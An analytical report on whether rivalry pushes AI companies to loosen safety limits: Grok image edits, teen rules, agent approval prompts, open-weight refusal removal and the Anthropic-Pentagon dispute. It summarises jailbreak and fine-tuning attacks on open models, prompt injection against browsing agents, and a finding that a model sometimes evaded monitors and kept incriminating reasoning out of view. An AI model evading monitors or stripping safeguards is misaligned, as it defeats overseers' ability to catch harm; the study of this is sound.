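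This retreat was incomplete. In the weeks after X's announcement, Reuters reporters who uploaded pictures of themselves and their colleagues could still get sexualised versions from Grok. xAI also kept much of its other sexual content, and in March TechSpot still described Grok as known for its Spicy mode and looser guardrails. xAI restricted sexualised images of real people, which had identifiable victims and carried the greatest legal risk, more tightly than sexual material about invented characters.

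xAI moved before its rivals did, so the order of events doesn't help much in judging its motives. Competition may still have been a cause, because Grok had far fewer users than ChatGPT, and a smaller company can use permissiveness to get attention that it can't win on quality. Ideology could also explain the decision, since Musk had promoted Grok from the start as less restricted than its competitors. The two motives are hard to separate when a company's political message is also its marketing.

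OpenAI and Google did not respond by letting their users undress strangers too. OpenAI shelved its own adult mode two months later, and Thurrott suggests it had reason to avoid trouble like Grok's. The scandal can't explain OpenAI's first delay, which came before most of the public outcry, but it may have strengthened the objections of staff and investors in March. If so, a rival's looser limits helped to preserve OpenAI's restriction, because OpenAI could see the consequences without experiencing them itself.

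### Tighter rules for teenagers

While its plans for adults stalled, OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's limits for teenagers. In early August 2026 it updated ChatGPT's main models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that the company had trained the new GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic role-play and not to present itself as a replacement for human relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the update, states that these rules apply to users OpenAI believes are under 18. In the same update OpenAI removed the limit on how many text messages free users could send, which made heavy use easier.

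ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, lists tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content for users aged 13 to 17. The teen version is also not allowed to suggest it has feelings for the user. Elgan takes the launch as an admission that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and leaves the harms in for adults because they are profitable. That goes too far, since an adult may reasonably want a violent story or a frank answer about a dangerous sport. But OpenAI showed that it can apply much stricter limits to some users without withdrawing the product.

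On 30 October OpenAI announced another round of limits. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026), ChatGPT will give teenagers less information about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless, and will limit its reconstructions of past mass attacks. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that OpenAI may end chats that are fixated on violence. The company accepts refusing more harmless requests in exchange for more protection, so a 16-year-old who innocently asks how an alarm works may get a vaguer answer.

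Nothing suggests that OpenAI made these changes to match a rival. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) links the August launch to several lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people. Lawmakers were also writing rules for chatbots and minors. Lawsuits by bereaved families impose the kind of cost that kept the limit in place in the two-firm example.

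Whether the stricter rules work is less certain. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk". ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but some other protections got worse after the launch. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, but the parents' accounts received no alerts.

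OpenAI's own tests don't show a fall in safety for under-18s. The table compares the June release of GPT-5.5 Instant with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built the tests from difficult conversations, and a score of 1 would mean the model always followed the rules for teenagers.

| Under-18 test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
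| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

Only emotional reliance got slightly worse. OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the models, so even the larger improvements are uncertain.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These gains may not extend to the other two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, which OpenAI assessed in a separate October report.

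The Institute's findings and OpenAI's scores can both be accurate. OpenAI measured the model's answers, while the Institute tested a whole product, including the system that is supposed to alert parents. Improving the model does not fix alerts that fail to arrive.

The August report does show a significant fall in the tests for users in general, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score for avoiding prohibited sexual content dropped from 0.970 to 0.914. This looks like a side effect of retraining, because OpenAI also added a separate safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotica from reaching users. It probably wouldn't have done that if it wanted to loosen its rules quietly.

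### Agents that stop to ask

An AI agent that edits files, runs programs or uses websites can do damage that a chatbot can't. In early products, the user therefore had to approve many of the agent's actions.

The prompts take more of users' time than it might seem. If an agent asks for approval 40 times during a task and each answer takes 15 seconds, the user spends ten minutes answering. Even more time can be lost while the agent waits for an answer. If the user goes to lunch for an hour and the agent stops after two minutes to ask whether it may run a test, it does nothing for the other 58.

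Frequent prompts also protect people less than they appear to. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of prompts. Someone who has just approved 30 harmless commands may not read the next one. Removing a prompt that nobody reads reduces safety very little, which supports the view that some loosening corrects excessive caution.

Coding products quickly began asking users for permission less often. When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, it asked before changing files or running most commands. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, released that April, let users choose whether to approve every change, approve only commands, or let the agent work without approval inside one folder with no internet access. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent can act freely because it can't reach anything else.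 Anthropic said the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

In March 2026 Anthropic went further with an "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks any that look dangerous. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-Review, in which a second model decides some requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes a section on whether the models comply with Auto-Review.

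Browsing products have kept more of their confirmation prompts than coding agents have. OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent released in January 2025, asked users before placing an order or sending an email, and its successor, ChatGPT agent, asked before actions with serious consequences. Anthropic's browser extension offered a mode with fewer prompts in August 2025 but kept some checks on sensitive actions. An email can't be taken back once it is sent, whereas a coding agent's mistake inside a sandbox is usually easy to undo.

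Browsing agents also face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message to turn the agent against its user. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23% before, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. An improvement that large would justify fewer confirmation prompts whatever rivals were doing, although attackers can try many times.

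OpenAI also now checks all of Astra's work with tools that look for signs that the model is acting against its instructions, and says this takes significant computing power. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra triggered roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

Unlike a human's approval, this monitoring has the weakness of relying partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded, although OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. Replacing approval prompts with monitoring means relying on a system that a capable model can sometimes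 fool instead of a person who may not be paying attention.

Rivalry is a plausible reason that companies now let users run commands without approving each one, but the order of events doesn't establish it. Cursor, a code editor, already offered this by early 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic added similar options within months of each other. When every company moves this fast, almost any change follows some rival's move. Demand for these options is strong because programmers pay well and want to leave agents running. But a company with no competitors would also want to meet that demand, as with Branwen's argument about tools and agents.

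Approval prompts may become harder to keep as agents run longer. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that works through the night can't ask about each step without waking its user, so its developer has to decide in advance what it may do without approval.

### How often a rival came first

The three cases contain five loosenings, counting xAI's sexual companions separately from Grok's edited photographs.

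| Loosening | Was a large rival already more permissive? | Later reversed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer Bing chats | Yes, ChatGPT | No |
| xAI's companions and Spicy mode | No | Not by March 2026 |
| Grok's editing of real people's photographs | No | Partly, by xAI under pressure from regulators |
| Erotica in ChatGPT | Yes, Grok | Yes, by OpenAI before launch |
| Fewer approval prompts | For most developers, yes | No |

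A more permissive rival came first in three of the five cases. That is weaker evidence of rivals' influence than it sounds, because among ten companies with different levels of strictness, nine have a more permissive rival. A company that loosens a limit for purely internal reasons will therefore usually seem to be following someone. OpenAI's erotica plan is the only one of the three that was announced shortly after a particular launch by a rival, and OpenAI had been considering the idea for over a year by then. If OpenAI's March 2025 image policy counts as a sixth case, a more permissive rival came first there too, but the evidence that the rival prompted the change is no stronger.

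Two of the five loosenings were at least partly reversed, both after opposition from outside the product's market. xAI faced pressure from regulators, and OpenAI from its own staff, advisers and investors. There is no sign that either company retreated because customers moved to a stricter competitor, as would be expected in a race to the top. The loosenings that lasted gave users something they plainly wanted and harmed few identifiable people.

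These are well-known cases, and companies probably make many smaller changes that nobody reports. A loosened limit is also easier to notice when it causes a scandal, so the true rate of reversal is likely lower than two in five.

### What would prove the cause

Internal documents could settle some of these questions. For Bing, the relevant ones would be the test results behind each increase in the limit. If Microsoft set a standard for the chatbot's behaviour in long conversations and raised the limit whenever the model met it, rivals had little to do with the decision. If it doubled the limit in late March without new test results, Bard's opening would be a much better explanation.

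The most useful records on ChatGPT's adult mode would date from July to October 2025. A forecast of how many subscribers OpenAI might lose to Grok would show that the company had considered the threat, but not that it acted because of it, since companies routinely analyse competitors before doing what they already planned. An earlier plan with the same launch date would suggest that xAI made no difference.

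A coding company could test the question directly by showing fewer prompts to randomly chosen users. If those users stayed longer, the company could estimate how many customers it was losing because of the prompts. Its internal messages could then show whether managers worried about customers leaving for a competitor or just wanted to sell a more useful product.

Such documents are most likely to become public through court cases. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI had cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o to launch it a day before a Google event. Messages from the weeks before the launch could confirm or refute this allegation, though it concerns the time spent on testing rather than the removal of a limit. Regulators investigating Grok can also demand internal records, but they may publish only a summary.

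Lawyers select the most damaging passages, and one email that mentions a competitor can make a complicated decision look simple. Two documents would be more convincing if they showed that staff recommended keeping a limit, a rival then launched a product without it, and managers overruled the staff with no new evidence about safety. Competition would then be very hard to dismiss as the cause.

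## Do a company's limits matter if users can remove them?

Users may remove a company's restriction even if the company resists pressure from its rivals. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. Three days later Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched a version without most of the refusals. Wright's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) reports that the start-up advertises AI that "doesn't say no".

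A refusal that users remove after three days protects very few people. Its removal might also weaken the limits on closed models, because their developers could reasonably ask why they should refuse something that anyone can get elsewhere. The strength of that argument depends on how many people use modified models and how far open models trail the best closed ones.

### Why refusals come off

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, from trillions of words of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that called this kind of change a "wrapper" on top of the model's abilities. Someone with the weights only has to stop the model from refusing, without teaching it anything about the forbidden subject.

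People can even remove refusals by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues found that one of the strongest protections available quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, but people who run their own copy can leave these out.

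### What removal costs

In 2023, researchers showed that users could cheaply remove a model's refusal training. Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's for less than $0.20, using ten examples and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent under $200 fine-tuning the largest Llama 2 chat model, which then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. OpenAI could respond by screening the examples customers sent to its service, but Meta couldn't do the same for Llama 2 because users could download the model and fine-tune it themselves.

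The price has since risen, probably because the models are bigger. GLM-5.3 has more than four times as many parameters as that Llama model (320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Anthropic researchers removed its refusals with about 2,200 hours of GPU time, which cost roughly $4,400. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports their estimate that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. The researchers' edits cut the refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss of ability on science questions.

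Even $4,400 is a weak deterrent because only one person has to pay it. If that person shares the result with 1,000 others, the cost averages about $4.40 per person.

Many attackers wouldn't need to edit the model. In the Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The lowest rate came from giving the model a false but respectable reason for the request. None of these attacks succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on.

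Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it benefits if buyers distrust open models. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with other open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers overcame these refusals by asking again a few times.

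### A market in modified models

Most modified models circulate on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 original models there whose makers had deliberately removed safety training, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier counted 11,598 uncensored models, averaging 15,461 downloads each.

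Multiplying the earlier study's figures gives about 179 million downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026) reports over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026. The periods and methods differ, but modified models seem to be a modest part of the open-model market. Downloads overstate the number of users, because a program may fetch the same model many times. They are also unevenly spread. The tenth most popular uncensored model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total.

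Removing refusals used to take some knowledge of how models work internally. In November 2025 a free tool automated it, and the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The number of new applications using such models had started rising earlier, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 by late 2025. 10a Labs links that growth to software that made the models easier to install. Inconvenience appears to have held users back more than a shortage of models did.

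10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for things like fraud or malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots. A language model sorted the applications and no human checked the results, so these shares are rough.

One account that had posted 936 compressed copies of models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but other copies of those models are still available.

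Companies sell uncensored models too. Venice.ai commissioned one from a well-known independent developer and charges $0.20 per million input tokens. It also sells access to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A customer can therefore use Claude for ordinary work and switch to the uncensored model, through the same account, when Claude refuses a request.

Abliteration appears to be targeting developers tired of refusals, such as those who complained about Fable 5 in June. Its version of GLM-5.3 is meant for work like testing computer security. But a spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Even a business that sells models without refusals has kept some, perhaps because the legal and reputational harm from dropping them would outweigh the extra sales.

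### Filtered pictures in Stable Diffusion

Stability AI, a London company, released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022 with a filter that blocked sexual images. The filter was separate code that users could switch off by changing a few lines. The company later tried to build a restriction into an open model by changing what the model learned.

For version 2.0, released on 24 November 2022, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data instead. An automated detector estimated the probability that each picture was unsafe, and the company discarded any that scored above 10%. This also removed many harmless pictures of people. Users complained that the new model drew bodies badly and could no longer imitate well-known artists, although the second problem came mainly from a change in the component that interprets prompts.

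Version 2.1 followed 13 days later. Stability AI said it had listened to users and made the filter less aggressive while still removing most adult content. For the last part of the training, it raised the cut-off for removing a picture from a 10% chance of being unsafe to 98%. This clearly corrected some errors, because a picture with an 11% chance of being unsafe is probably harmless. But a 98% cut-off goes well beyond that, since it also lets in many pictures that the detector scored as likely to be unsafe.

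Stability AI was also competing with its own earlier work. Users already had version 1.5, which was trained on far more pictures of people, and many kept using it. A company that hosts its model can retire the old version when it launches a stricter one, but an open-weight developer has to persuade users to switch.

Users who wanted sexual images could also fine-tune the newer models on pictures they supplied. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

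### Do bypasses make companies give up?

A company might decide that a limit isn't worth the complaints if determined users get around it anyway. Cases where this plausibly happened are hard to find.

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 is the closest case. Stability AI released the weights of a rival generator, Stable Diffusion, on 22 August 2022. Four weeks later OpenAI lifted its ban on uploading and editing photographs of real faces, and nine days after that it abolished DALL-E's waiting list. OpenAI attributed the change on faces to better safeguards. The timing suggests that a free and much less restricted alternative also mattered. But that would be ordinary competition, because people could use Stable Diffusion without jailbreaking DALL-E.

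A more recent case is weaker evidence. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that OpenAI had just made its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open model, a week earlier. Axios didn't say that the release prompted OpenAI's update, which had probably been in preparation for longer than a week.

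OpenAI's first well-known restricted release doesn't support the claim either. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, and by August two outside researchers had published a replica. OpenAI released the full model in November, but said it was following its original schedule even though others had released larger models in the meantime.

Companies have more often responded to a bypass by tightening the limit. In January 2024, after users got around the filters in Microsoft's Designer to make sexual images of Taylor Swift, Microsoft strengthened the filters. Anthropic responded similarly in June 2026 with a new classifier for Fable 5. Stability AI also tightened its limit by moving from a removable filter to filtered training data, although it later relaxed the limit.

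This pattern makes sense for a company that hosts its model, because people will blame it for harm if it leaves a known weakness open. An open-weight developer has to act before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and gave only selected security partners access during that time.

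Public cases probably understate how often companies give up on fixing jailbreaks, because a company has good reason to announce a fix but little reason to announce that it has stopped trying.

Bypasses can also loosen limits indirectly. Anthropic's new classifier in June flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one. If every repair does this, complaints will build up until the company relaxes the limit. Customers will then appear to have caused a change that began with a jailbreak.

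### What a model never learned

Removing refusals is easy because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested keeping that knowledge out from the start. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded documents that contained several listed keywords, about 8% of the main training data. A milder filter used a small classifier to recover harmless documents in the last stage of training. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

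The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology asked without a list of answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still substantially resisted this training, whereas earlier protections had consistently failed within a few hundred steps.

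That is a big improvement, but the attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $70 at the price of about $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. A serious attacker could afford much more. The models were also small by current standards, and the tests measured factual knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon.

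Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a second protection prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text. This weakness matters more for agents that can search the web, though a person who can find the right document needs the model less.

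How much training data a developer removes also matters. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The two did about equally well on biology, presumably because half of a large amount of biology text is still enough to learn from.

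Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well against toxic language or very narrow scientific topics. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and tested how dangerous it would then be. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing, then to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

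After retraining, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat human experts, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned more biology. Testing only the released version would have badly understated what the model could do once retrained.

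The retrained model was slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal biology tests, worse on the other three, and weaker at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach this level in biology or hacking.

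OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. It treated this comparison as more important than in previous releases because it could do little to prevent misuse once the weights were public. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, which helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that the larger version of gpt-oss now has over 3 million downloads a month.

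Here other companies' open models did make it easier to justify dropping a restriction. The comparison is sensible for a single release, but it can mislead when every developer uses it. Suppose five developers released models one after another, each scoring 4 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each could truthfully say it had added little, but together they would have added 20 points. OpenAI's fixed risk level guards against this, because a model that crosses it counts as dangerous regardless of what else is available.

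### Four to seven months of protection

A closed model's refusals protect the public mainly against things open models can't yet do. Open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by well under a year, according to recent estimates.

| Tester | Open model | Months behind the best closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
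| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 follows from that comparison. Vonk reports CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3. The research group Epoch AI's estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seem to be catching up, though AISI warns that they may not match the most recent jumps in closed models as quickly.

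How close GLM-5.3 looks to the leading closed models depends on the test. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built a complete exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, in 56 of 410 attempts, and GLM-5.3 did so in 50. But on another set of exploit tasks, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a score of 9.4% and the best American model 44.4%. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result by an open model, but it trailed the leading closed models.

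Hardware requirements add some protection. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. But people can rent the hardware or pay a company like Abliteration to run a modified version for them. Open models are also inexpensive to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Open models haven't forced every company down to their level. Uncensored models have been easy to find since 2023, yet closed chatbots still have many of their refusals. ChatGPT still doesn't offer erotica, and Claude resisted nearly all the attacks in the McGill audit. Most customers choose a closed model for its quality, and the company that runs it still has to answer for what it produces. Open models therefore do more to reduce the protection a restriction gives the public than to make the restriction too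 expensive for the company to keep.

A delay of four to seven months helps more in software security than in biology. Software companies can find and repair many flaws in that time, but a country can't develop and distribute a vaccine against an unknown pathogen nearly as fast. Fortunately, filtering the training data, which is the hardest restriction to remove, seems to work better for biology than it is likely to for hacking. But filtering only protects the public if every developer of a capable open model does it, because anyone could use a single unfiltered model instead.

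## Can a company refuse a government customer?

Most customers who dislike a limit can complain, find a way around it or buy from someone else. A national government can also offer contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it can punish a company that turns them down. Limits on military and surveillance use therefore test whether a restriction can survive when one very large buyer wants it removed.

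Two of Anthropic's main rivals relaxed their military rules before that test came in 2026. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept its bans on developing weapons and harming people. It said it wanted broad rules that were easier to apply, and that the old wording made it unclear whether the policy allowed national-security work the company approved of, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

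In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Pentagon drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Unlike OpenAI, they mentioned rivals, but they seem to have meant rival countries at least as much as rival companies. Competition between companies may have mattered too, since Meta had opened its Llama models to US defence agencies three months earlier.

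### Two bans in a Pentagon contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

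Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The terms allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model it had already delivered.

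In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Before the dispute became public, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

### The February ultimatum

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Another dispute made the talks harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested the complaint rested on a misunderstanding,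 and Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to the use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until late afternoon on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans. Lin later found the two threats hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

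Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. But on 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

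### One label under two laws

Hegseth had acted against Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the sanctions challenged in her court. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It reasoned that a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war (Hendrix 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

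According to MeriTalk, the two rulings meant that Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still sell to other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon. The final rulings left a similar split.

| | California court | Washington appeals court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed |
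| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Main effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contracts |

The courts' disagreement about motive matters to other AI companies. If the Pentagon was punishing criticism, a company that kept the same bans quietly might have avoided the label. But if the refusal alone was enough to bring on the label, any supplier with similar terms is at risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment.

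Anthropic argued that it had no way to switch Claude off. The Washington majority replied that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" during the hearing. But that worry applies to any supplier, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

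On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

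The government has not acted consistently. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April. In September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A supplier can apparently keep some government business during such a dispute if its product is hard to replace.

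### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the sanctions. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI said it had kept its bans on using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's bans.

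OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. It said its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, that it would control its own safety systems, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. Anthropic had no comparable way to stop a forbidden use of Claude once the Pentagon had the model.

The contract was weaker. In the excerpts OpenAI published, the ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI said the agreement also held the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, so later policy changes would not loosen the limit. Even so, the clause adds little to those rules.

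Critics focused on surveillance, and OpenAI soon revised the deal, as AiNews reported in *Pentagon Labels Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk as OpenAI Revises Defense AI Deal*. Altman said the new text would bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract change. He admitted the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's safeguards work better than Anthropic's bans would have, because the use is classified.

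### Contracts lost and apps downloaded

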